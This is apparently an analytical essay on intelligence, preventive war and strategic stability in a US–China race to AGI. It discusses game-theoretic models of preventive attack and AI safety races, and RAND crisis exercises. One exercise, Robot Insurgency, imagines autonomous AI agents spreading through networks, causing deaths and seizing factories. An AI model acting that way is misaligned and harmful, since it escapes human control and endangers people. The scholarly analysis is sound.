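# Knowledge of Rivals, Intelligence Collection and Strategic Stability in AI Competition

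## What it means to understand a rival, and why stability depends on it

States that compete over advanced AI have to judge one another's progress mostly from the outside. Suppose an intelligence service tells its government that a rival is about a year from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The government has to decide whether the report is true and how to respond. It could ignore the report, speed up its own programme, propose talks, sabotage the rival's computers or bomb them. It could start a needless war if it bombs because of a false report, or face a much stronger opponent if it ignores a true one.

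American policy analysts already discuss this choice. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that American officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they would intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the proposal to a general audience as a case for considering strikes on Chinese data centres. The CNAS report also recommended a technically sophisticated way to track a rival's inputs to AGI, which suggests that current tracking would be a weak basis for such a decision.

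Part of the difficulty is that people define "AGI" differently. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate papers written for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, and its contributors could each choose a definition. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller of RAND did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and his definition required it to be able to improve itself. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. A report that a rival is a year from AGI could therefore be true in Brundage's sense and false in Mueller's. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026)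 wanted to drop definitions based on benchmark scores and ask instead whether a system can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or change military outcomes. They also noted that expert timelines to AGI had shortened.

Superintelligence is a further threshold, at which AI surpasses people in nearly every domain. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses a narrower test, counting only strategically important domains, and this is probably the test a defence ministry would care about. Much of the alarm over either threshold comes from beliefs about what would follow. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that states could be driven into an all-out race by the expectation that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. CNAS doubts that the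 advantage would come automatically, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence. So even a true report that a rival had reached either threshold would not show how soon its lead would matter militarily.

### Stability and the two kinds of attack

The vocabulary for such judgements comes from the Cold War. Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms in fear of each other. Crisis stability, one part of this, means that neither side in a confrontation gains by attacking first. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) traces the theory to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that the fear of a surprise attack can itself push a state to attack. If each side's weapons can destroy the other's before launch, each has a reason to strike first and knows that the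 other does too. Schelling argued that this fear could lead to war when relations were already very bad, for whatever reason, though he did not think most wars would begin this way.

Acton treats crises and arms races as the same worry on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can launch its weapons within minutes or hours, raise their alert level within days, redeploy them within months or build more over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike the previous summer, and he redeployed missiles to Cuba partly because of this news. The plan was months old by then, so the change was in his knowledge of it.

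Governments use the term "strategic stability" loosely, as Acton also found, and much of the Chinese literature denies that it applies to relations between China and the United States, because it holds that stability requires a rough balance of power. Others include knowledge of the rival in the definition. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes strategic stability as a situation in which states *perceive* a stable balance of both intentions and capabilities, and so see no need to start or escalate a war except by deliberate choice. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar connection in a 1990 joint statement, quoted in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*, in which they pledged "to ensure strategic stability, transparency and predictability".

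The main physical basis of nuclear stability is second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. These are chiefly submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard for a rival to find. An AI system that could locate submarines or disable command networks would threaten the ability to retaliate, so reports about AI can also bear on nuclear stability. The political scientist James Fearon, writing alongside Kreps and colleagues, thinks that AGI is unlikely to give any state high confidence in a disarming strike against well-prepared forces. The attacker could not rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, random movement and systems cut off from outside networks. Mueller argues that leaders act on what they expect of the technology, so a leader who wrongly believes that a rival is about to gain such a capability may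 still attack. Fearon's argument is the better guide to what AGI could do, but it will not reassure a government that rejects it.

A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and preemptively when it believes the rival is about to strike. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not. Preemption depends on warning of events days or hours away, such as missile units leaving their bases, whereas prevention depends on a forecast that may run years ahead. Bombing data centres to keep a rival from AGI would be preventive, as would many of the quieter acts that Mueller includes, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. The side that is ahead may also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might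 go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others. Scholars have used formal models of war to study in detail how far doubt about a rival adds to that temptation.

### Capability, progress and intention

A state may know three things about a rival's programme. Present capability is what the rival's systems can do now. Rate of progress is how fast that is changing, and so when the rival might cross some threshold. Intention is what the rival plans to do with the technology, including whether it is seeking AGI at all. A report that a rival is a year away from such a threshold combines judgements of capability and progress but leaves out intention.

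A state can know what a rival's current models can do without knowing how fast the rival is progressing or what it intends. Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model that anyone can download. American engineers can run it for weeks and learn a great deal about what it can do, but much less about the laboratory's rate of progress, because the laboratory may be holding back a stronger model or may have found a cheaper way to train the next one. Rehman's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, compares the shock that followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's low-cost breakthroughs with the American surprise at the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. Testing the model would also not show what the Chinese government wants the technology for.

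Of the three, the rate of progress looks especially hard to judge in AI. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble anticipating or monitoring it with precision. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable, and Rehman doubts that either side will have intelligence good enough to recognise when superintelligence arrives. If that is right, an estimate of "a year" for the rival's progress is more precise than the evidence could support, and a careful government would ask for the range behind it.

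A rival's intentions are hard to judge even where the evidence is public. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* contrasts the major American laboratories, all of which name AGI or superintelligence as their goal, with China's leading laboratories, which speak of helping their country to lead the world in AI by 2030. CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach and concluded that it was a messy mixture of all four, with AGI becoming a higher priority for Beijing but not the fixed goal it is in Silicon Valley. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they can, and then put it to better use. This matters for the response because a laboratory that trails and does not hurry could belong to a state that is losing the race or to one that never entered it, and only the losing state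 has much reason to attack.

### From collection to belief

Intelligence collection is the gathering of information on a rival, and five kinds of it matter most for AI.

Agents are people with inside access, such as a laboratory engineer or an official who sees the laboratory's budget, who pass on what they learn. They can report on plans and motives that no sensor records, but they take years to recruit and may be lying or working for the other side. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. It can catch people discussing their real schedule, but encryption defeats much of it. Imagery from satellites and aircraft shows buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not the programs that run inside. A state's satellites and other remote sensors are called its national technical means, and they let it watch a rival's forces without entering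 the rival's territory.

Computer intrusion means breaking into a rival's networks to copy data, which in an AI laboratory could include training code, test results or the model itself. Open sources are everything a rival or its companies let the public see, including research papers, job advertisements, financial accounts, purchasing notices and released models. They are cheap and plentiful, but the rival chooses much of what goes into them.

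In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states detect destabilising AI projects through espionage, including cyber espionage, and deter them by threatening sabotage. The same network access can serve espionage or sabotage, so a victim who discovers an intruder cannot easily tell which the intruder intended. Rehman points out that hacking a private company's servers in peacetime could look like a serious provocation.

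Collection supplies only fragments. Analysts fit these together into a judgement and say how confident they are in it, but leaders may still believe something different. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft gathered radioactive particles on paper filters (a kind of physical sampling that has no obvious counterpart for AI). The evidence was good, yet Rehman recounts that some senior American officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that their country's monopoly was over. They accepted it only after seeing further intelligence that pointed the same way.

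Leaders can also overestimate a rival's AI. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in the life of a technology, when people overestimate its effectiveness, and later "trust gaps", when they underestimate it. Horowitz is writing about how armed forces adopt AI, but a government that overrates AI in general will probably overrate its rival's AI too. Mueller adds that companies and individuals who want to attract investment have far more influence over beliefs about AGI than the American government does. A company's fundraising campaign may therefore shape a head of government's view of the rival's programme before the intelligence service delivers its first assessment.

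### A working scale

A rough scale for how well a state collects the intelligence it needs runs from "poor and nascent" to "good but declining." Poor and nascent collection is young and yields little reliable knowledge, though it may be improving. Good but declining collection has long yielded reliable knowledge but is now losing sources or access. Each label describes both a level and a trend, and other combinations are possible, such as good and improving or poor and stagnant.

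A government's level of understanding can be defined fairly exactly by how often its intelligence collection makes two kinds of error. A false alarm reports a threatening programme or breakthrough that does not exist, and a missed warning fails to detect one that does. In an invented example, a government initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is a year from AGI. If its collection is poor, it receives a warning 60% of the time when the rival is that close and 20% of the time when it is not. A warning then raises the probability to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. If its collection is good, with rates of 90% and 2%, a warning raises the probability to about 83%. If no warning comes, the probability falls to about 5% with poor collection and about 1% with good collection.

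| Invented example, starting from a 10% chance | Poor collection | Good collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a real breakthrough produces a warning | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of a false alarm when there is none | 20% | 2% |
| Probability of a breakthrough after a warning | 25% | 83% |
| Probability of a breakthrough after no warning | 5% | 1% |

A government that attacked on a warning from the poor collection would hit a harmless programme three times out of four. Real agencies are worse off than the example suggests, because they have no past cases of AGI against which to measure their error rates. Nuclear analysts can at least test their methods on past weapons programmes.

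Whether intelligence collection is improving or declining matters mostly for the decision to wait. If it is improving, a year's delay will give the government a better picture of the rival, but it will also give the rival another year. If it is declining, today's picture may be the best the government will get for some time, and leaders may keep trusting an old estimate after the sources behind it are gone.

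A state can grade high on this scale for one question about a rival and low for another. It may count the rival's missile silos from orbit and have little idea what its AI laboratories are training. Kreps, in the volume with Brundage and colleagues, explains that nuclear systems consist of visible hardware that outsiders can count, while much of the progress in AI sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Grades can also differ within a single programme, since a state may find a large data centre without being able to establish what its owners are running in it. Nuclear intelligence was uneven in the same way, even at its best. Cold War models of stability concentrated on factors such as silo hardness and missile accuracy, partly because, as Acton observes, analysts could quantify them. They could not quantify bad advice, pressure or misperception, any of which might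 have decided whether a leader struck first.

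## How uncertainty about a rival's programme creates pressure to attack

A government's doubt about whether its rival is secretly arming is one form of misperception that can be modelled mathematically. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013), a political science paper, shows when that doubt alone can lead to war. The paper is about military programmes in general, and its main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

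Debs and Monteiro disputed an older explanation of preventive war, which starts from economic growth. When one state grows faster than another, the slower one may prefer to fight while it still can, because the faster one cannot make a binding promise to behave moderately once it is strong. Scholars call this a commitment problem. Debs and Monteiro objected that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, and a state that expects to be attacked if it arms can decide not to.

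### The model

The model has two players, a "target" that can arm and a "deterrer" that can attack to stop the target from arming. They divide a prize of fixed size in each of two periods. The first period goes as follows.

1. The target decides in secret whether to arm. Arming costs it an amount k, and the weapons will be ready only in the second period.
2. The deterrer receives a signal. If the target is arming, there is a probability p that the signal shows it. If the target is not arming, the signal never shows anything, so there are no false alarms.
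3. The deterrer either attacks, which destroys the investment, or offers the target a share of the prize.
4. The target accepts any offer at least as good as what it could expect from fighting.

In the second period, an armed target would do better in a war, so the deterrer has to offer it more. Let G = δ[w(1) − w(0)] be the value of that improvement, where w(1) and w(0) are what the target would expect from a war with and without the new weapons, and δ is the weight that both states give to the future. Because the prize is fixed, the deterrer loses exactly what the target gains. Let C be the part of the prize that war would destroy.

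If G is no larger than k, arming is not worth its cost even if nobody notices, so the target does not arm. If G is larger than k but no larger than C, the target arms and the deterrer accepts it, because a war would do the deterrer more harm than the shift in power. Both cases end in peace, however good or bad the deterrer's intelligence is.

The quality of intelligence matters when G is larger than both k and C. The deterrer will now attack if it detects the programme, so the target gains from arming only if it escapes detection, which happens with probability 1 − p. Arming is not worth its cost if

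(1 − p) × G ≤ k,

or, put the other way round, if the detection rate p is at least 1 − k/G.

With full transparency p equals 1, the left side is zero, and any positive cost is enough to put the target off. It would be paying for weapons that it was certain to lose in a war. The deterrer knows this and has no reason to attack, so the threat of preventive war keeps the peace without anyone carrying it out. (It is a peace on the deterrer's terms, since the target receives only what it could have won by fighting unarmed.)

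Peace breaks down when the detection rate is below the required level. If the target never armed, the deterrer would learn to trust the absence of a warning, and the target could then arm in secret and present the new weapons as a fait accompli. If the target always armed, the deterrer would attack regardless of the signal, and the target would have wasted its money. In the only stable outcome, the target arms some of the time and the deterrer sometimes attacks without evidence. Debs and Monteiro proved that a better signal makes war possible in fewer situations. Where war remains possible, a better signal makes it less likely and lowers the share of wars that the deterrer launches by mistake.

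They then let the game repeat indefinitely and assume that a preventive war stops the target from arming for a certain number of periods. A more effective attack stops it for longer, so the deterrer gains more from attacking, with no greater losses, and will attack on weaker grounds. The target knows this and arms less often. However, the deterrer attacks without evidence of arming just as often as before, because that frequency depends on what the target stands to gain and lose, not on how long an attack stops it from arming. Since fewer targets are arming, a larger share of the attacks falls on states that are not. More effective attacks also make war possible in cases where the deterrer would otherwise have let the target arm.

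Debs and Monteiro also found that the deterrer can only sometimes use concessions to persuade the target not to arm. The concessions have to be large enough to make up for the power the target gives up, but larger concessions make war more attractive to the deterrer, because war would disarm the target without them. In many models of repeated bargaining, patience makes cooperation easier. Here, a patient target cares more about its future power and asks for more, so a deal may be impossible even between two very patient states.

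### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government trying to deter its rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival has a secret programme. The government would lose 100 if the programme succeeded, and 20 if it launched an attack that was sure to stop the programme. It should therefore attack, as it should whenever it puts the chance of a programme above 20%.

Suppose also that the government's intelligence service never raises a false alarm, detects 20% of secret programmes, and has reported nothing. In 100 such situations, there would be 30 programmes, and the service would find six. That leaves 24 hidden programmes among the 94 cases in which it reports nothing, or about 26%. Waiting has an expected loss of about 26, so the government attacks, although it has no evidence of a programme.

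A service that detects 90% of programmes would find 27 of the 30, leaving three hidden among the 73 cases in which it detects nothing, or about 4%. The expected loss from waiting is now about 4, so the government waits. Both governments started with the same suspicion and detected nothing, but only the second could be much reassured by that. With these numbers, a government switches from attacking to waiting when its service's detection rate reaches about 42%.

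The government with the weak intelligence service attacks every time, and 70 of its 100 attacks hit a rival with no programme. The government with the strong service attacks 27 times, always hitting a rival that has a programme, and misses three programmes. Its average loss is 8.4, compared with 20 for the other government, so better intelligence collection benefits even a government that doesn't care about the people it would have attacked by mistake.

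This treats the 30% as fixed, but a rival that knows the detection rate will take it into account when deciding whether to arm, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. Suppose success is worth 100 to the rival and a secret programme costs it 30. By the condition above, the rival gives up arming once the detection rate reaches 70%. The table shows the model's equilibrium at three detection rates.

| Illustration: the rival knows the detection rate | 20% detection | 60% detection | 90% detection |
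|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival arms | 24% | 38% | 0% |
| Chance of attack when there is no alarm | 63% | 25% | 0% |
| Overall chance of attack | 64% | 42% | 0% |
| Share of attacks that hit a rival that is not arming | 74% | 36% | no attacks |

At 90% detection the government stops attacking, where before it attacked 27 times in 100, because there is no programme left to attack. But when detection rises from 20% to 60%, the rival arms more often. A government that trusts its intelligence is less inclined to attack when it finds nothing, and the rival takes advantage of this restraint. Attacks still become rarer overall, and far fewer of them are mistakes. However, a government whose collection had improved from poor to middling might find more secret programmes than before and wrongly conclude that its better intelligence had achieved nothing.

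The benefit at 90% also depends on the rival knowing how likely it is to be caught. Intelligence services usually hide their successes because a rival who learns of a source can cut it off. A rival that underestimates the service may go ahead, leading to an attack that both sides could have avoided.

In the same example, suppose attacks become easier or more effective, so that the government loses 10 instead of 20 by attacking. If the detection rate stays at 20%, the rival arms only 12% of the time. The government still attacks as often as before when it detects no programme, and the share of its attacks that hit a rival with no programme rises from 74% to 87%.

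### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the model to explain why the United States attacked Iraq, a much weaker state, on poor evidence. American leaders believed that Iraqi nuclear weapons would greatly change the balance of power in the Middle East, and they expected a quick and fairly cheap war. In the model's terms, G was large and C was small, so even a modest suspicion was enough to prompt an attack. American intelligence could not rule out a secret programme, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the administration was much less willing to accept that doubt. The article's title echoes Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who spoke of "known unknowns" in February 2002 when a reporter asked for evidence about Iraq.

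United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By early March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that it had no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, but the United States invaded later that month. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. The model predicts that a strong attacker with weak intelligence will sometimes start a preventive war like this one, against a state that is not arming.

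The Iraq case fits the model imperfectly. In the model the deterrer can only fail to see a programme that exists, but in October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding a programme when it was not. Because the model leaves out such false alarms, it attributes the attack entirely to the failure to rule the programme out. It also leaves out a reason Saddam Hussein had for staying ambiguous, which was to keep Iran unsure about his weapons. And the case supports the theory only to the extent that American leaders based their decision on Iraq's weapons, which historians still dispute. If those leaders mainly wanted to remove Saddam, better intelligence would have changed the public argument for the war more than the decision.

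### How far the model fits AI

A secret government project to build AGI would fit the model quite well. A state would choose to pay for it, might hope to hide it until it was finished, and could decide against it if it expected detection and attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to deter such projects by threatening sabotage, relies on this mechanism.

Much AI development, by contrast, is commercial. Companies train large models because they expect customers and investors to pay for them, and they would do so even if no government had any military interest in the result. This matters a great deal for the transparency result, because if expected profits exceed the cost of development, then k, the net cost of "arming", is negative and no detection rate can satisfy the condition, not even 100%. The state's power would grow even though its rival could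 see it growing.

That brings back the older explanation that Debs and Monteiro wanted to restrict. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that writers since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts of power it brings, as a cause of war. They fear that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, could make such a shift very fast. A government in this position might attack because it could see that it was falling behind, rather than because it was uncertain about its rival's programme.

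Transparency may still help with commercial AI. An attack would destroy the profits along with the military advantage, so a credible threat might persuade a government to restrain its companies. The two main rivals probably differ in how easily they could do this. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes China's AI enterprise as more centrally controlled than America's, which suggests that Beijing could halt a programme more easily than Washington could. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI that a private American laboratory had built. Such doubts would give them less reason to fear an American lead, and so less reason to attack.

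An attacker's potential losses are also harder to estimate than in a model with a single kind of war. Mueller's possible targets include data centres, chip factories, power lines, AI models and the people who build or finance them. Some methods, such as a cyberattack or sabotage too subtle for the victim to recognise, might carry little risk for the attacker. Mueller notes that if a state has little enough to lose from an attack, it has little reason not to try, even when the attack will probably fail. A state might therefore be tempted to launch a covert cyberattack on suspicions too weak to justify bombing. The attacker would lose more if the victim traced the attack and retaliated, and much of the danger depends on whether attackers judge that chance correctly.

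A rival with spare data centres, copies of its models and trained staff might recover from an attack within months. In the repeated version of Debs and Monteiro's model, peace can hold when an attack's effects are short-lived, because a destructive war is not worth fighting if it delays the target only briefly. This reasoning does not rule out sabotage that takes little effort, because the attacker could keep it up.

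Mueller suggests that a state could discourage attacks by spreading out its facilities, hardening them, or hiding them. All three lower the attacker's expected gain, but hiding facilities also makes the rival less able to rule out a secret programme. A government that hides its data centres could therefore raise the rival's suspicion and invite easier or broader attacks on whatever the rival can find. On the model's logic, visible redundancy looks safer than concealment.

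Mueller also discusses reassurance, for example through transparency or agreements to share technology. Like offering a target concessions in return for not arming, this may fail if one side believes that AGI will bring lasting dominance, because the other may have nothing to offer that is worth as much.

The model also leaves out uncertainty about how a war would go. Its players disagree only about whether the target has armed. Rendall and colleagues argue that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Each government could then know a lot about the other's research and still badly misjudge the balance of power, so finding the rival's data centres would not help much.

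In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a game-theoretic model by adding risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse, proliferation or AI that does not do what its makers want, and finds that the extended model can produce conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the only interest the players share is avoiding the cost of war. Governments that took the shared risks seriously would value winning less, which means a smaller G in that model. Most other formal work on AI races studies whether competitors cut corners on safety, which is a separate danger from attack.

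### What leaders believe AGI is worth

All of this depends on G, the size of the expected shift in power, which nobody can measure for AGI. Burdette and Demelash built a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applied it to AGI development. They judge such a war unlikely in absolute terms, though the risk rises as leaders expect more of the technology. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues were similarly cautious in their 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

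The newsletter Import AI discussed what follows from the retitled version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. If the danger is highest when leaders believe in very powerful AI, people who explain the technology's potential to governments could be making war more likely. The alternative is to leave governments ignorant of something that may transform their security. Import AI doubted that informing them is obviously right, though most people would say it is. Silence would be a poor strategy in any case, since AI companies regularly describe their products' potential in public.

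Since leaders act on what they expect of AGI, as Mueller argues, G depends on their beliefs at least as much as on the technology. He lists four abilities that enthusiasts have attributed to a state with AGI:

- offensive military and cyber power that no other state could resist
- defences strong enough to stop a large nuclear attack
- explosive economic growth
- control over information good enough to manipulate a rival's political system

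A leader who expects all four will value the prize very differently from one who expects a useful office technology.

In the worked example, suppose the government with the 90% detection rate comes to believe that it would lose 1,000 rather than 100 if a rival programme succeeded. Its suspicion after hearing nothing is still only 4%, but the expected loss from waiting is now about 41, compared with 20 from attacking, so the government with the good intelligence service now attacks too. The suspicion needed for an attack has fallen from 20% to 2% because of a changed belief about the technology, even though the rival and the quality of the collection are the same as before.

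It also raises the detection rate needed to deter the rival. If the rival values success at 1,000 and the programme still costs 30, the required rate rises from 70% to 97%. Very few intelligence services could honestly promise that rate for any secret programme, let alone one that is mostly software. So if both governments accept the grandest claims about AGI, keeping the peace would require almost perfect transparency.

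Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, gives reasons to doubt this belief and to think that G is much smaller between nuclear powers. New weapon designs still have to go through engineering, production and training before they can matter in war. He thinks the greatest military gains might come from a far more efficient defence industry, which would depend more on politics and organisation than on AGI. A state with such an industry still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent, or easily coerce even North Korea. Fearon concludes that states have less reason to take extreme measures to keep a rival from getting AGI first.

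Two other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues differ over which uncertainty is worse. Kreps sees the main danger in a long period before AGI when states are deeply unsure about one another's capabilities and intentions, which is close to the problem that Debs and Monteiro modelled. Brundage worries that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The state could be quite certain of this and still be mistaken. Better intelligence collection would reduce the first danger more than the second, unless it could also show what the rival's systems were unable to do.

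Fear alone would not be enough to start a war. As Mueller argues, deterrence must also fail, meaning that leaders must decide that force is a good idea given its likely consequences. This probably explains much of why these researchers think a war is unlikely, even though the incentives to attack look alarming when considered alone. The United States and China can do each other enormous damage, and a leader who fears losing an AI race has good reason to fear a nuclear war more.

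### Crisis exercises

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers at RAND have asked people to act out such decisions. Participants in their Infinite Potential series simulate a meeting of the senior officials who advise an American president on national security.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Each run opened with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for direct government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. The scenario thus contains both situations discussed above: a rival government that has chosen to race and a company whose progress came from ordinary business.

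Participants had to judge two sets of claims about AI's capabilities for themselves, one implied by China's 12-month schedule and the other made by the American company. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The size of the first-mover advantage participants expected also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but undermine stability with China.

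Participants who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some of the lead over China in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Everyone had received the same intelligence report, but they disagreed about what to do, largely because they disagreed about what AGI was and what it would be worth, as one would expect from Mueller's argument. Predd and colleagues also found that judgements about how much time was left depended on how each participant defined AGI.

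A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, dealt with uncertainty about who was responsible for an attack that had already happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report under the same title, described four runs that began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had occurred around the world. Participants learned only a week later in the story that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own, which had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

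In the first turn, the best response to one suspect ruled out the best response to another. If China was responsible, participants regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks.

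Participants also said that doubt about whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action. Debs and Monteiro's deterrer reacts to weak intelligence in much the same way. The participants did find some steps that bought time and made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, or isolating data centres that might be compromised. Every group thought the government should invest in faster ways of tracing AI-enabled cyberattacks.

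The series of exercises includes Robot Insurgency and another scenario called Cyber Surprise. Writing for RAND, Girven presents it as a way to bring structured experience to a policy field that is still largely speculative. This is a reasonable use of wargames. According to War on the Rocks, they draw out human judgement under uncertainty and pressure where real data are scarce. They are good at showing which facts people ask for first and which plans are missing. The difficulty of attributing the attack came up in all four runs of Robot Insurgency, so it was probably more than one group's preoccupation.

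The exercises cannot show how likely a real government would be to attack. Each lasted about two hours, needed no preparation and had no consequences for the participants. All the participants played the American side, so no Chinese team could misread their moves or surprise them with its own. Smith and colleagues report that 50 people took part in Robot Insurgency, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. One group consisted mostly of junior analysts. The organisers chose many participants for their knowledge of AI policy or interest in it, and such people may take AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

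The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of intelligence, because every group in a scenario received essentially the same reports, apart from small changes between runs. The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran an earlier set of crisis simulations in early 2023 as a randomised controlled trial, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the researchers varied how much they knew about the level of AI in a rival's national security system. Combining that method with a scenario like Two Moonshots would test the theory more directly. Researchers could give some groups a firm report on the Chinese programme, others a doubtful one and others none, then count how many groups of each kind recommended an attack. The intervention exercise that CNAS has proposed would be well suited to this test.

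## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a technology race safer

Two states racing to build a dangerous technology could cause a disaster without ever attacking each other, if one of them skipped the tests that would have caught a fault. Debs and Monteiro's finding that near-certain detection keeps the peace does not cover this danger, because their model does not include accidents. Other researchers have modelled races in which every competitor must trade safety against speed, and they find that a competitor who learns how far a rival has got will sometimes take more care and sometimes much less.

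### The first result

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

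A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − η, where η is the "enmity" between teams. At η = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at η = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range μ measures how much capability matters. When μ is large, the weaker team usually cannot close the gap by cutting safety.

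Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The results for two teams follow, with s capped at 1.

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, both choose s = μ/(2η).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(1 + η).
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/η, where Δ is its lead in capability.

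The race is safest when no team knows its own capabilities or its rivals', because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has little idea whether cutting corners would help it. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this condition, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would succeed. This does not describe today's companies well, since they train one successful model after another. The more useful comparison now is between a race in which each company knows only its own capabilities and one in which every company knows everyone's.

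### One rival far behind, another close

The formula for public capabilities follows from the laggard's incentive to overtake. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard must lower its own to s − Δ to draw level. Winning at that level would give it a payoff of s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The leader can choose no more safety than the level that leaves the laggard indifferent between the two. Solving s − Δ = (1 − η)s gives s = Δ/η, so a leader with a narrow lead has to accept low safety to keep it.

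Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.9. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. Now suppose both capabilities become public.

If the rival turns out to be at 0.3, the lead is 0.6, which is more than enough for the leader to choose complete safety, and the risk falls from 40% to zero. If the rival is at 0.8, the lead is 0.1, so the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80%. If the rival is at 0.6, disclosure leaves the risk at 40%. With this level of enmity, disclosure makes the race safer whenever the leader is ahead by more than a third of its own capability.

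Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how often rivals turn out to be close. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams.

| Average chance of disaster | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 3, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 3, enmity 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

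With enmity at 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the average risk until μ reaches about 1.67 and raises it after that. When capabilities are private, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, teams take large risks if they are close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. At maximum enmity, disclosure never lowers the average risk.

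### Adding luck

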